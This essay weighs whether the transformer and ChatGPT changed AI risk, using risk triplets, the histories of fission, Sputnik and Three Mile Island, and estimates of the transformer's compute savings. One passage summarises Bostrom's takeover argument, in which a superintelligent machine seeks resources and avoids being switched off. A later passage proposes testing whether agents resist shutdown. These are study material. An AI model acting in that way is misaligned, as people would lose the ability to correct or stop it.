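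The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100,000 people in a small country take advice from an AI program, and that analysts have listed three scenarios. A television documentary then raises the share of adults who are very worried about the program from 5% to 50%, but the program and its use stay the same. The last two columns show what would happen if, instead, ten times as many people used the program, or if a new version made an attack on the power grid ten times as likely.

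| Scenario (all figures invented) | Deaths per event | Events a year at first | After the documentary | With ten times the users | With a new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice poisons a group of users | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Criminals use the program to shut down a hospital | 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attackers use the program to black out the country | 5,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
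| Expected deaths a year, all scenarios | | 2 | 2 | 11 | 6.5 |

Concern rose tenfold but no triplet changed, so the expected toll is still two deaths a year. Ten times as many users would raise it to 11, even with the same technology. The new version raises it only to 6.5, but that may be the most serious change in the table. It increases the frequency of an event that kills thousands from once in 10,000 years to once in 1,000, which a single total would not show.

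### Fission, Sputnik and Three Mile Island

Technology, attention and risk have not always changed together. With nuclear fission, the technology and the risk both changed before most people knew. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin in December 1938 that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split. Newspapers reported the discovery in 1939, but the American bomb project was secret. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. From then on, one aircraft with one bomb could destroy a city, which was a new scenario. The public learned of it on 6 August, when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. An estimate of the danger based on newspaper coverage in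 July would have been close to zero.

Sputnik was nearly the reverse. The satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, was a harmless object that weighed about 84 kilograms and carried a beeping radio transmitter. Both superpowers had announced satellite plans two years earlier, but the launch still alarmed Americans, and within a year Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for science teaching. The rocket that launched it was more dangerous, because Soviet engineers had designed it to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, but its successful test flight that August had attracted much less interest.

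The threat from such missiles also grew more slowly than the alarm. American politicians warned for the next few years of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. So the risk did change near the time of Sputnik, but the change came before the public reaction and was smaller than people feared. ChatGPT is similar in one respect, since it publicly demonstrated a model that OpenAI already had.

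The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, increased attention to a hazard that had been there all along. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open on one of the reactors. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Regulators later estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, less than a chest X-ray gives. More than 100,000 people nevertheless left the area.

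The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, so little happened and few people outside the industry heard about it. Two years before that, the Reactor Safety Study had identified small coolant leaks as an important route to a melted core. Many experts raised their estimates of the danger after 1979, but the higher estimates applied just as well to 1978. If anything, the risk fell afterwards, because the accident led regulators to demand better training and control rooms.

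The social amplification of risk framework, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues published in 1988, explains how an accident that did so little physical harm could have such large effects. Most people learn about a hazard indirectly, through scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners, friends and others known in the framework as amplification stations, who each select some of the information, interpret it and pass it on. The message tends to grow stronger when there is a lot of coverage, when experts disagree in public, and when the story is dramatic or evokes powerful symbols. All of this happened in 1979. Officials contradicted one another for days, nuclear power reminded people of nuclear weapons, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, had opened 12 days before the accident.

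People then act on what they've heard, which leads to further effects such as lawsuits, lost sales, new rules and distrust. Kasperson and colleagues compare these effects to ripples that spread from the people near an accident to the company, then to its industry, and sometimes to other technologies. They also use the term "signal value" for what people take an event to reveal about the future. A train crash that kills 50 people may have little signal value because people understand trains, while a minor accident in an unfamiliar system can have a lot.

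In the framework, the same stations can also play a danger down, as happened for a long time with radon gas in houses. The level of public interest in AI, low before 2022 and high afterwards, is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. High signal value can also be reasonable, since a chatbot's mistake may harm nobody and still give useful information about what later systems could do.

### Why some people discount the public reaction

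Among people who deny that the attention after ChatGPT amounts to a new risk profile, some think AI is less dangerous than the public now fears, and others think it was always extremely dangerous.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to describe current AI, predict its near future and recommend how society should treat it. Electricity and the internet are normal in this sense, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect large economic effects to take decades, because new methods have to become products and organisations then have to adopt them. If they are right, the downsides, such as inequality, will probably resemble those of earlier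 technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

Slow adoption by companies is a good reason to expect employment to change slowly, but it doesn't protect against criminals, who can do harm with AI without reorganising a company first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. Their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance (whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more) and on how resilient society can become. They restate it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that replies to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. He argues that AI has risks that even its developers don't know about until they appear, and that these could justify extraordinary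 measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. In terms of the triplets, the two sides disagree mostly about whether safeguards can keep up.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). (Bommasani was a lead author of the 2021 report on foundation models.) They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, with very capable models remaining widely available. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They still expect the speed of AI's impact to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change, and they call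 resilience the most neglected defence. So they think the risks have changed since 2022, but that institutions can manage them if governments and organisations carry out serious reforms.

Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* (2024), is more dismissive. He argues that faults in conventional software have done far more damage than AI has, yet get very little coverage. He also describes how quickly opinion changed. In 2016 an Obama administration report advised that long-term worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "should have little impact on current policy", but by 2023 prominent researchers were signing a statement about extinction. Arkoudas attributes much of this change to sensational journalism and to ChatGPT, which made human-like AI seem plausible because people could hold a conversation with it. His comparison with conventional software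 is reasonable evidence about common failures up to 2024, but much weaker evidence about rare scenarios with enormous consequences, since these may leave no trace in the record until one happens.

Other critics thought the public had become worried about the wrong things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied within two days. According to *Future Shock*, an article in the Harvard Data Science Review, they complained that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted people from existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power. They also mentioned the explosion of synthetic media, which comes partly from the new models. They objected to the choice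 of scenarios but never claimed that the technology made no difference.

The oldest group has worried about AI since long before ChatGPT. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably outstrip human powers before long and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 how an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the fullest version of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

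1. Engineers may one day build a machine much more intelligent than any human.
2. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so the machine could have almost any goal.
3. For nearly any goal, it helps to have more resources and to avoid being switched off. The machine would therefore have reasons to seek both.
4. If its goals conflict with human ones, people could permanently lose control of it.

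The book came out three years before the transformer, and none of the steps in its scenario mentions transformers or LLMs. The scenario's likelihood could still have changed since then. The argument applies to any sufficiently intelligent machine and doesn't include a date, but the probability for the next decade depends on how close engineers are to building such a machine. If LLMs brought the first step nearer, that probability rose even though the steps stayed the same.

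LLMs may also have made some versions of the story less likely. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario commonly discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team builds a program that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. Byrnes reports that most safety researchers now think this extremely unlikely or already disproved, largely because they expect LLMs to develop smoothly into superintelligence. Those researchers have therefore revised the triplets because of LLMs, in this case downwards.

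Byrnes himself accepts much of the old scenario. In *My AGI safety research*, dated 4 December, Byrnes (2026) says his main threat model hasn't changed since 2019. He thinks human intelligence comes mostly from one fairly uniform learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is different from LLMs and more powerful. When researchers discover something like it, he expects training to need 1,000 times less compute than it did for LLMs in 2022, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. He also guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. Tens of thousands of groups could then build a superintelligence, and governments would gain little from watching the largest data centres.

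Byrnes says these are guesses, and his essay asserts that LLMs will never reach superintelligence without arguing for it. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, found little hard evidence that making LLMs larger will stop working soon. However, prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever also doubt that scaling will be enough.

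Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, the LLM boom could affect the danger. He thinks an AI could more easily survive without people if the world already had enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems, and companies are now buying enormous numbers of chips for LLMs. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that developers spent most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, but a laboratory that found a better method today could give it huge computing power almost immediately.

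### Why others think the technology changed the risk

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), Bronwyn Howell argues that existing risk management does not work for generative models. Howell distinguishes risk, where people know roughly what could happen, from uncertainty, where they do not. Engineers built older AI from precise rules, so they could manage it with methods developed for other software. Generative models produce endlessly varied outputs, and people use them inside social systems that nobody fully understands. Howell concludes that risk-based regulation cannot prevent harms that nobody could have known about beforehand. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly distinguishes LLMs from the "big data" systems that current rules address.

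Someone can believe that the risk changed fundamentally and still oppose heavy regulation of AI as a whole. Howell, for example, thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns, and she recommends rules for specific uses, ways to compensate victims, and perhaps insurance.

Kaplan and Garrick would probably not accept that uncertainty makes it impossible to analyze a technology's risks. They define probability as a degree of belief, and they argue that people need it most when data are scarce. Their "other" category is meant for the surprises Howell describes. Howell's own remedy also depends on some estimate of the odds, because insurers have to set a price. Her argument is more convincing as a claim that safeguards that once caught most problems now miss many of them.

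*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and two co-authors, 2025) makes that claim in more detail. A predictive system does one job, such as scoring loan applications. Evaluators can test it on past cases held out of its training data and count how often it predicts the known outcome correctly. Such a test has an obvious target, it can cover the situations in which people will use the system, and other evaluators can repeat it. A generative model has no single job, so evaluators test its general abilities with sample questions, and the scores may be a poor guide to its behaviour once another company has adapted it. The paper uses this difference to criticise SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and Barocas think developers can't judge this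 well without knowing how people will use the model.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. The developer of a predictive system often works closely with the customer and can foresee most of the ways it might fail. A generative model may pass through several companies that each change it, so it's hard to say afterwards who should have foreseen a particular harm. Wang and Barocas also list dangers that predictive AI lacked or had only in a limited form, such as invented libels, cloned voices, outputs that closely copy protected works, and help with making biological or chemical weapons. They note that the weapons threat still depends on what an attacker can do in the real world.

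Their argument thus includes both new scenarios and failing safeguards, but it gives no figures for how often any of these harms occurs. It also compares two kinds of software rather than the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, and some generative harms are older than that release. Deepfake videos, for example, began to spread in 2017. Wang and Barocas attribute the main difference to self-supervised training with no specific task in view, and treat the transformer as a common but optional design choice. If they are right, the risk profile did change, but neither the transformer nor ChatGPT's release fully explains the change.

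### Evidence that would decide between them

Journalists report more AI incidents when their readers are interested, so a higher count may not mean a higher risk. Better evidence would come from records that institutions kept in the same way before and after 2022, such as those of poisonings or fraud losses, adjusted for the number of users. If total harm rises while harm per user stays level, the increase comes from having more users. If harm per user rises, either the technology or people's habits have changed.

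Researchers can test whether a scenario is new by having two groups of people with similar training attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task. One group would use a search engine and software from 2021, and the other would use a current model. A large difference in their results would be hard to explain by publicity.

Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with Thompson depends on who benefits from a given ability. In computer security, for instance, researchers can measure how quickly defenders repair the flaws that AI finds and attackers exploit them. If defenders keep up for several years while capable models are widely available, the case for resilience gets stronger. If losses keep growing even where organisations have invested heavily in defence, Thompson's view gains support.

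To test Howell's argument, it would be useful to compare the harms that developers listed before a release with the serious failures that followed. The share of failures that nobody had listed would be a rough estimate of how much probability belongs in the "other" category. If this share is much higher for generative models than for predictive ones, existing methods have stopped working. A similar share for both would suggest that Howell has described an old problem with all new technology. Wang and Barocas's claim about testing could be checked by measuring how well scores from before release predict how often a model fails in use.

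In 2025 Byrnes wrote that no AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and he expects LLMs never will. An LLM that did so would count heavily against his view, and a small group that matched today's best models with a thousandth of the compute would count in its favour. The older arguments are harder to test because they make few predictions about any particular system. The most relevant evidence for them is whether AI agents seek resources or resist shutdown when nobody has told them to, and whether they do so more often as they become more capable.

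## Measuring how far the transformer departed from the technical trend

Under Dosi's definition, a paradigm shift should appear as a break in a long-run technical trend at about the time engineers start working from different knowledge. The transformer suits this test well because its designers published exactly what they changed, and other researchers have estimated how much computing power the change saved. The estimates range from about 7-fold to several hundred-fold, largely because they apply to models of very different sizes.

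### How a recurrent network reads a sentence

A recurrent network turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and takes in the vectors one at a time. It keeps a running summary called the hidden state and updates it at every word:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the vector for word number *t*, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the summary of the words before it, and *f* is a function whose weights the network learns in training. Given "Anna lost her keys", the network computes a summary of "Anna", uses that to compute a summary of "Anna lost", and so on. To predict the fourth word, it can use only its summary of "Anna lost her".

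Early words tend to fade from this summary. In a simplified network that keeps 90% of the old summary at each step, the first word's share falls to about 0.5% after 50 steps. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design from 1997, reduces this fading by using trained gates to control what the summary keeps or discards.

The gates don't make training faster. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a computer can't work out *h*₃ before *h*₂, or *h*₂ before *h*₁, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Adding processors doesn't help much with a single long passage.

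Attention, the first answer to the memory problem, came three years before the transformer. Translation systems at the time used one recurrent network to encode the source sentence as a single fixed-length vector and another to write the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. They instead kept a vector for every source word and had the second network calculate how much weight to give each vector before it wrote each word. When translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", for example, the network could skip the first two English words and focus on "Area" to write "zone".

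They tested the idea on translation from English to French, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and the score no longer fell sharply on long sentences. But the word vectors still came from recurrent networks, so the system was as slow to train as before.

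### How a transformer reads it

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and removed the recurrence. In a transformer, each token's vector gives rise to three others, which the model obtains by multiplying it by learned weights. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position. The key represents what the token has to offer, for matching against queries, and the value is the information that the token passes on. The whole calculation fits in one line:

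Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d*ₖ is how many numbers each key contains. Multiplying *Q* by *K*ᵀ (*K* turned on its side) gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each of a token's scores and divides by the sum of these results for that token, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Without dividing by √*d*ₖ, long vectors would produce very large scores. Nearly all the weight would then go to one token, and training would provide almost no signal about how to improve.

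In this example with invented numbers, a model has processed "Anna lost her" and is updating its vector for "her". The query for "her" is (1, 0, 1, 2), so *d*ₖ is 4 and its square root is 2.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
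| her | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

To get the third column, the model multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results. For "Anna" this is 1×2 + 0×0 + 1×0 + 2×1 = 4. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (2, 2) ≈ (7.1, 1.4)

The new vector for "her" consists mostly of information about Anna. The calculation would work just as well if Anna's name had come 500 words earlier, because it goes directly from one token to the other.

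In each of six layers, the 2017 model ran eight of these calculations in parallel, then passed the results through a small ordinary neural network. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the designers added a pattern of numbers to each token's vector to mark its position.

### Training in parallel, and what it costs

When developers train a transformer, they already have the whole text, so they can train the model on every prediction in it at the same time. For example, it can predict "lost" from "Anna", "her" from "Anna lost", and "keys" from "Anna lost her" all at once. To prevent the model from using the later words to make these predictions, Vaswani and colleagues set the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. No position has to wait for the result at another, so each layer becomes a few large matrix multiplications, the kind of work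 graphics chips do fastest.

This advantage applies to training and to reading a user's request, but a finished transformer still writes its answer one token at a time.

The cost is that attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. For a text of *n* tokens with vectors of *d* numbers, Vaswani and colleagues compared how the requirements grow:

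| | Recurrent layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | *n* × *d*² | *n*² × *d* |
| Steps that have to happen in order | *n* | constant |
| Steps linking the first word to the last | *n* | constant |

By this rough count, attention needs *n*/*d* times as many operations as recurrence. The 2017 model used vectors of 512 numbers, so a 50-token sentence took about a tenth as many operations in an attention layer as in a recurrent one, while a 100,000-token document would take nearly 200 times as many. Attention therefore saved computation when translating single sentences, but the computation it required became a serious problem once people started giving LLMs whole books.

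### The first results, and a measure of the saving

Vaswani and colleagues tested two transformers on translation. On English to German, the larger one scored 28.4 BLEU, more than two points above the best earlier result. The smaller one scored 27.3 after training that took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Google's recurrent system, GNMT, had scored 24.6 using 2.3 × 10¹⁹, so the smaller transformer did better with about a seventh of the compute. On English to French, however, it did worse than GNMT.

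The larger transformer scored 41.8 on English-to-French translation, against 40.6 for the best earlier single model. Neural translators had risen from Bahdanau and colleagues' 28.5 to 40.6 in under three years, so a further 1.2 points was ordinary progress. If the transformer broke the trend, it must have done so in training compute rather than translation quality.

Researchers measure this kind of saving as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the older method needs to match the newer one. If an LSTM needs 1,000 units of compute to reach some level of performance and a transformer needs 100, the gain is 10. For language models, performance usually means the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. At a loss of 5.3, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 1 in 200, and at a loss of 4.4 it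 is about 1 in 80.

Compute-equivalent gain counts operations but doesn't account for how long they take. A transformer could need as many operations as a recurrent network and still finish much sooner if its developer split the work across thousands of chips. The measure therefore leaves out the main advantage the transformer's designers were seeking.

### An estimate from published results

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the year it appeared. The first version of the paper, from March 2024, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. These savings came from better methods and data, on top of any improvement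 in chips.

They then allowed the formula to differ between transformers and other networks. With the same size and data, a transformer's loss was 4.6% lower. Because loss falls slowly as compute rises, an older design would have needed 7.2 times the compute to match it, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Ho and colleagues described the gain as nearly two years of progress. A 7.2-fold gain equals 2.85 halvings of the compute required, which take 24 months at 8.4 months each.

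In the final version, presented at the NeurIPS conference that December, Ho and colleagues raised the gain to 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Their preferred formula gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and the median across all the formulas they tried was 7.5 months. They still equated the transformer with nearly two years of progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI of its own work, gives the same figure and puts the next most notable innovation, a better balance between model size and training data, at 8 to 16 months.

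Ho and colleagues estimated a 9.6-fold gain, though later work sometimes says they found a 60-fold gain. The larger number probably comes from a passage in which they quote a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent translator with 61 times less compute. That comparison spans three years, so the 61-fold figure also includes other improvements made in between.

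Even that figure is uncertain, because researchers tended to adopt new methods and bigger budgets at the same time. Their effects on the loss are hard to separate with a statistical formula, so it helps to train both kinds of network under the same conditions.

### An estimate from new experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, all trained on the same web text. The transformer's advantage grew as the models got better. In the revised version of the paper, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. (The first version, from November 2025, gave 6.28 and 26.)

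They summarised the results with a power law for each design, where *C* is the compute in operations and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because language is partly unpredictable:

- Modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's gain grows in proportion to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. The gain therefore nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At the largest budgets of 2017, the extrapolated gain is about 77.

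Little else that Gundlach and colleagues tried had this effect. They also built a transformer in the 2017 style, without four later refinements, and its scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern 0.093. Together, the refinements saved only about a quarter of the compute, a 1.33-fold efficiency gain. The steeper curve apparently arrived with the original design, and this is the best evidence for a real break in the trend. Earlier studies disagree about whether the design steepens the curve. One on speech recognition also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, while one on translation found that mixing the two designs made little difference to how performance improved with more data.

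Gundlach and colleagues then reconstructed how much more efficient training became between 2012 and 2023. Their revised total is 3,360-fold, of which the switch from LSTMs to early transformers supplies a factor of 352. Dividing 352 by 3,360 gives about 10%, which is misleading because the gains multiply. All the other improvements together supply a factor of only about 9.5, since 352 × 9.5 ≈ 3,360. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and give fair shares:

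ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86 / 8.12 ≈ 72%

The 352 figure assumes 2023 budgets and compares the LSTM with a 2017-style transformer whose developers followed 2020 advice, which put too much of a growing budget into model size and too little into data. It is therefore not a later point on the curve that gives 77. Researchers corrected the advice in 2022, and that correction is one of the other improvements.

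These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way and held the loss at 10¹⁶ operations at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they did not hold that loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the revised figure.

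The LSTM may also have been trained with poor settings. Turning off one standard precaution against memorising the training data lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs as they have transformers. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably hid some of the transformer's advantage on long texts. The finding that the gain grows with scale is fairly convincing, at least for LSTMs of the 2017 type, though the figure of 352 is much less convincing.

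### Converting the gain into years of progress

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has studied how often technologies jump ahead of their own trends. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

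At one halving every 8.4 months, a 7.2-fold gain equals 2.0 years of progress and a 77-fold gain equals 4.4 years. Both are far below the threshold, even before subtracting any time that passed. A ten-year jump at that rate would require a gain of about 20,000-fold (2^(120/8.4)).

This calculation is partly circular. The halving time of 8.4 months comes from models published between 2012 and 2023, and nearly half of them were transformers. If the transformer sped up progress, it also shortened the halving time it is judged against, which makes its own jump look smaller. A fair test would use only the rate before 2017, but there is too little data from that period. Ho and colleagues left out the transformers and got a halving time of 8.8 months, but the confidence interval, from −30.6 to 34.8 months, is too wide to be informative. They also compared progress before and after various dates.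 Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, but only slightly faster after the other dates they tried, so they didn't regard this as strong evidence of a lasting acceleration.

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction suggests a much slower background rate. Without the switch to transformers, efficiency rose only about 9.5-fold in the eleven years to 2023, which is one halving every 3.4 years. The same gains then look very different:

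| Compute-equivalent gain | Halvings | Years of progress at one halving per 8.4 months | Years at one halving per 3.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (Ho and colleagues, first version) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| 9.6 (Ho and colleagues, final version) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 11.1 |
| 77 (Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets) | 6.3 | 4.4 | 21.3 |

The slower rate is a poor substitute for a real pre-2017 trend, because much of the 9.5-fold gain came later and that figure excludes improvements in data. It does show how the result depends on the earlier trend. A 77-fold gain counts as a moderate discontinuity if compute needs had been taking more than about 19 months to halve, but nobody knows whether they had. A large discontinuity is very unlikely at any plausible rate, and the transformer can't count as a robust discontinuity while the earlier trend is so uncertain.

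For comparison, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image-recognition errors, although that trend covered only two years of contests. Chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. A famous advance in AI can therefore be small when measured in years ahead of the trend.

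The measure also misses advances that change the speed of later progress. Jet-propelled cars never raised the overall land speed record by ten years' worth of progress at once, but the record soon went from rising 1.8 mph a year to rising 164 mph a year. The transformer may likewise have saved a modest amount of compute at first and more as training runs grew. Algorithmic progress may then have no single rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever larger transformers improves by about 63% a year when they compare it with LSTMs, but not at all when they compare it with an ordinary transformer of the same size. The models are the same in both comparisons, so a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a stated baseline.

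### Whether scale mattered more than the design

Many people credit the progress of LLMs to scale rather than to better methods, and a study by Ho and colleagues supports this view. Between 2014 and 2023, the compute used to train leading models grew about a million-fold, while better methods had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues estimate that scaling up models and data accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance.

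But how much a developer gains from scale depends on the design. Gundlach and colleagues' exponents imply that halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times more compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times more for an LSTM. A company that had spent the same money on LSTMs would have gained much less, and training would have taken far longer because LSTM training can't be spread over as many chips. Ho and colleagues similarly note that their estimate may be too low if the transformer made large amounts of compute worth using. Whether companies would have spent as much without it is a separate question.

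It's harder to show that the transformer was the only design that could have done this. *What comes after transformers?* (Schneider, 2024) surveys several rivals, including RWKV, retentive networks and state-space models such as Mamba. Most of them try to combine the transformer's fast training with the recurrent network's efficiency on long texts. Another rival, xLSTM, updates the LSTM with a larger memory and better parallel training. Schneider calls its results promising but notes that they came mostly from small models of around 1.3 billion parameters.

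Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, have since compared the xLSTM with transformers in models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. These models were more than 200 times larger than the ones Gundlach and colleagues trained. The xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss for the same compute, and the compute it needed grew only in proportion to the length of the text. Some caution is needed because the team includes inventors of the xLSTM, and Gundlach and colleagues found that inventors tend to report much larger gains for their methods than later studies do. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that recurrence itself was the obstacle. The old LSTM's inability to train in parallel and its small memory probably mattered more.

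Research on images produced a similar result. Convolutional networks, the older design behind AlexNet, examine small patches of a picture at a time, and by the early 2020s many researchers assumed that transformers had overtaken them. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images and found that they matched transformers trained with similar amounts of compute. In vision, at least, much of the transformer's apparent advantage came from the amount of training.

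The 2017 paper remains a real break from the recurrent networks of its time, despite these rivals. The xLSTM appeared seven years after the transformer, when its designers already knew that fast parallel training was essential. But the rivals suggest that the lasting discovery was broader than attention, and that several designs can turn huge amounts of compute into better predictions. The xLSTM would be part of a paradigm defined by that discovery, but a competitor to one defined by the transformer.

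By 2026, some commercial models combined attention with other mechanisms, making this boundary less clear. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, have nine Mamba layers for every attention layer, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next replaces attention in three out of four layers with a substitute that needs less computation. Both keep some full attention because it is better at retrieving exact details from far back in a text. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, also built a hybrid but returned to full attention later in 2025 after finding that the substitute did worse on problems with many steps of reasoning.

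## Checking whether researchers changed their methods and beliefs

A paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense should leave traces in researchers' papers and careers. Researchers stop using the old methods and model their work on new example problems. Some change fields or leave research. For a while they disagree about what counts as a good result, because a community's standards are part of its paradigm. Kuhn expected a crisis to come before the new methods, so the order of these events matters as much as their size.

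Most of the evidence comes from language research, the field where the transformer and ChatGPT appeared. Researchers there changed their methods quickly, mostly before ChatGPT, but there is little sign that a crisis preceded the change.

### The end of recurrent networks

In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 39,116 language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022. For each relevant paper, the model recorded the kind of network and whether its authors relied on recurrence, argued against it or reported its limitations. Recurrent networks peaked at 43% of papers in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from 0% to 47%. The labels are probably accurate enough to show a change this large. Two people labelled about 100 of the abstracts by hand, and the model's labels matched the final human ones for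 88% of the papers within the study's scope.

Language researchers did abandon recurrent networks within six years, but those networks had led the field for only a few years when the transformer arrived. The share of papers that relied on recurrence averaged about 20% in the study's baseline period, which began in 2013, and then tripled to about 61% by early 2016. Physicists, by contrast, had worked with Newton's laws for two centuries before they found a replacement.

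The change barely appears in citations. A disruption index measures whether later papers cite a work instead of the earlier work it built on:

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

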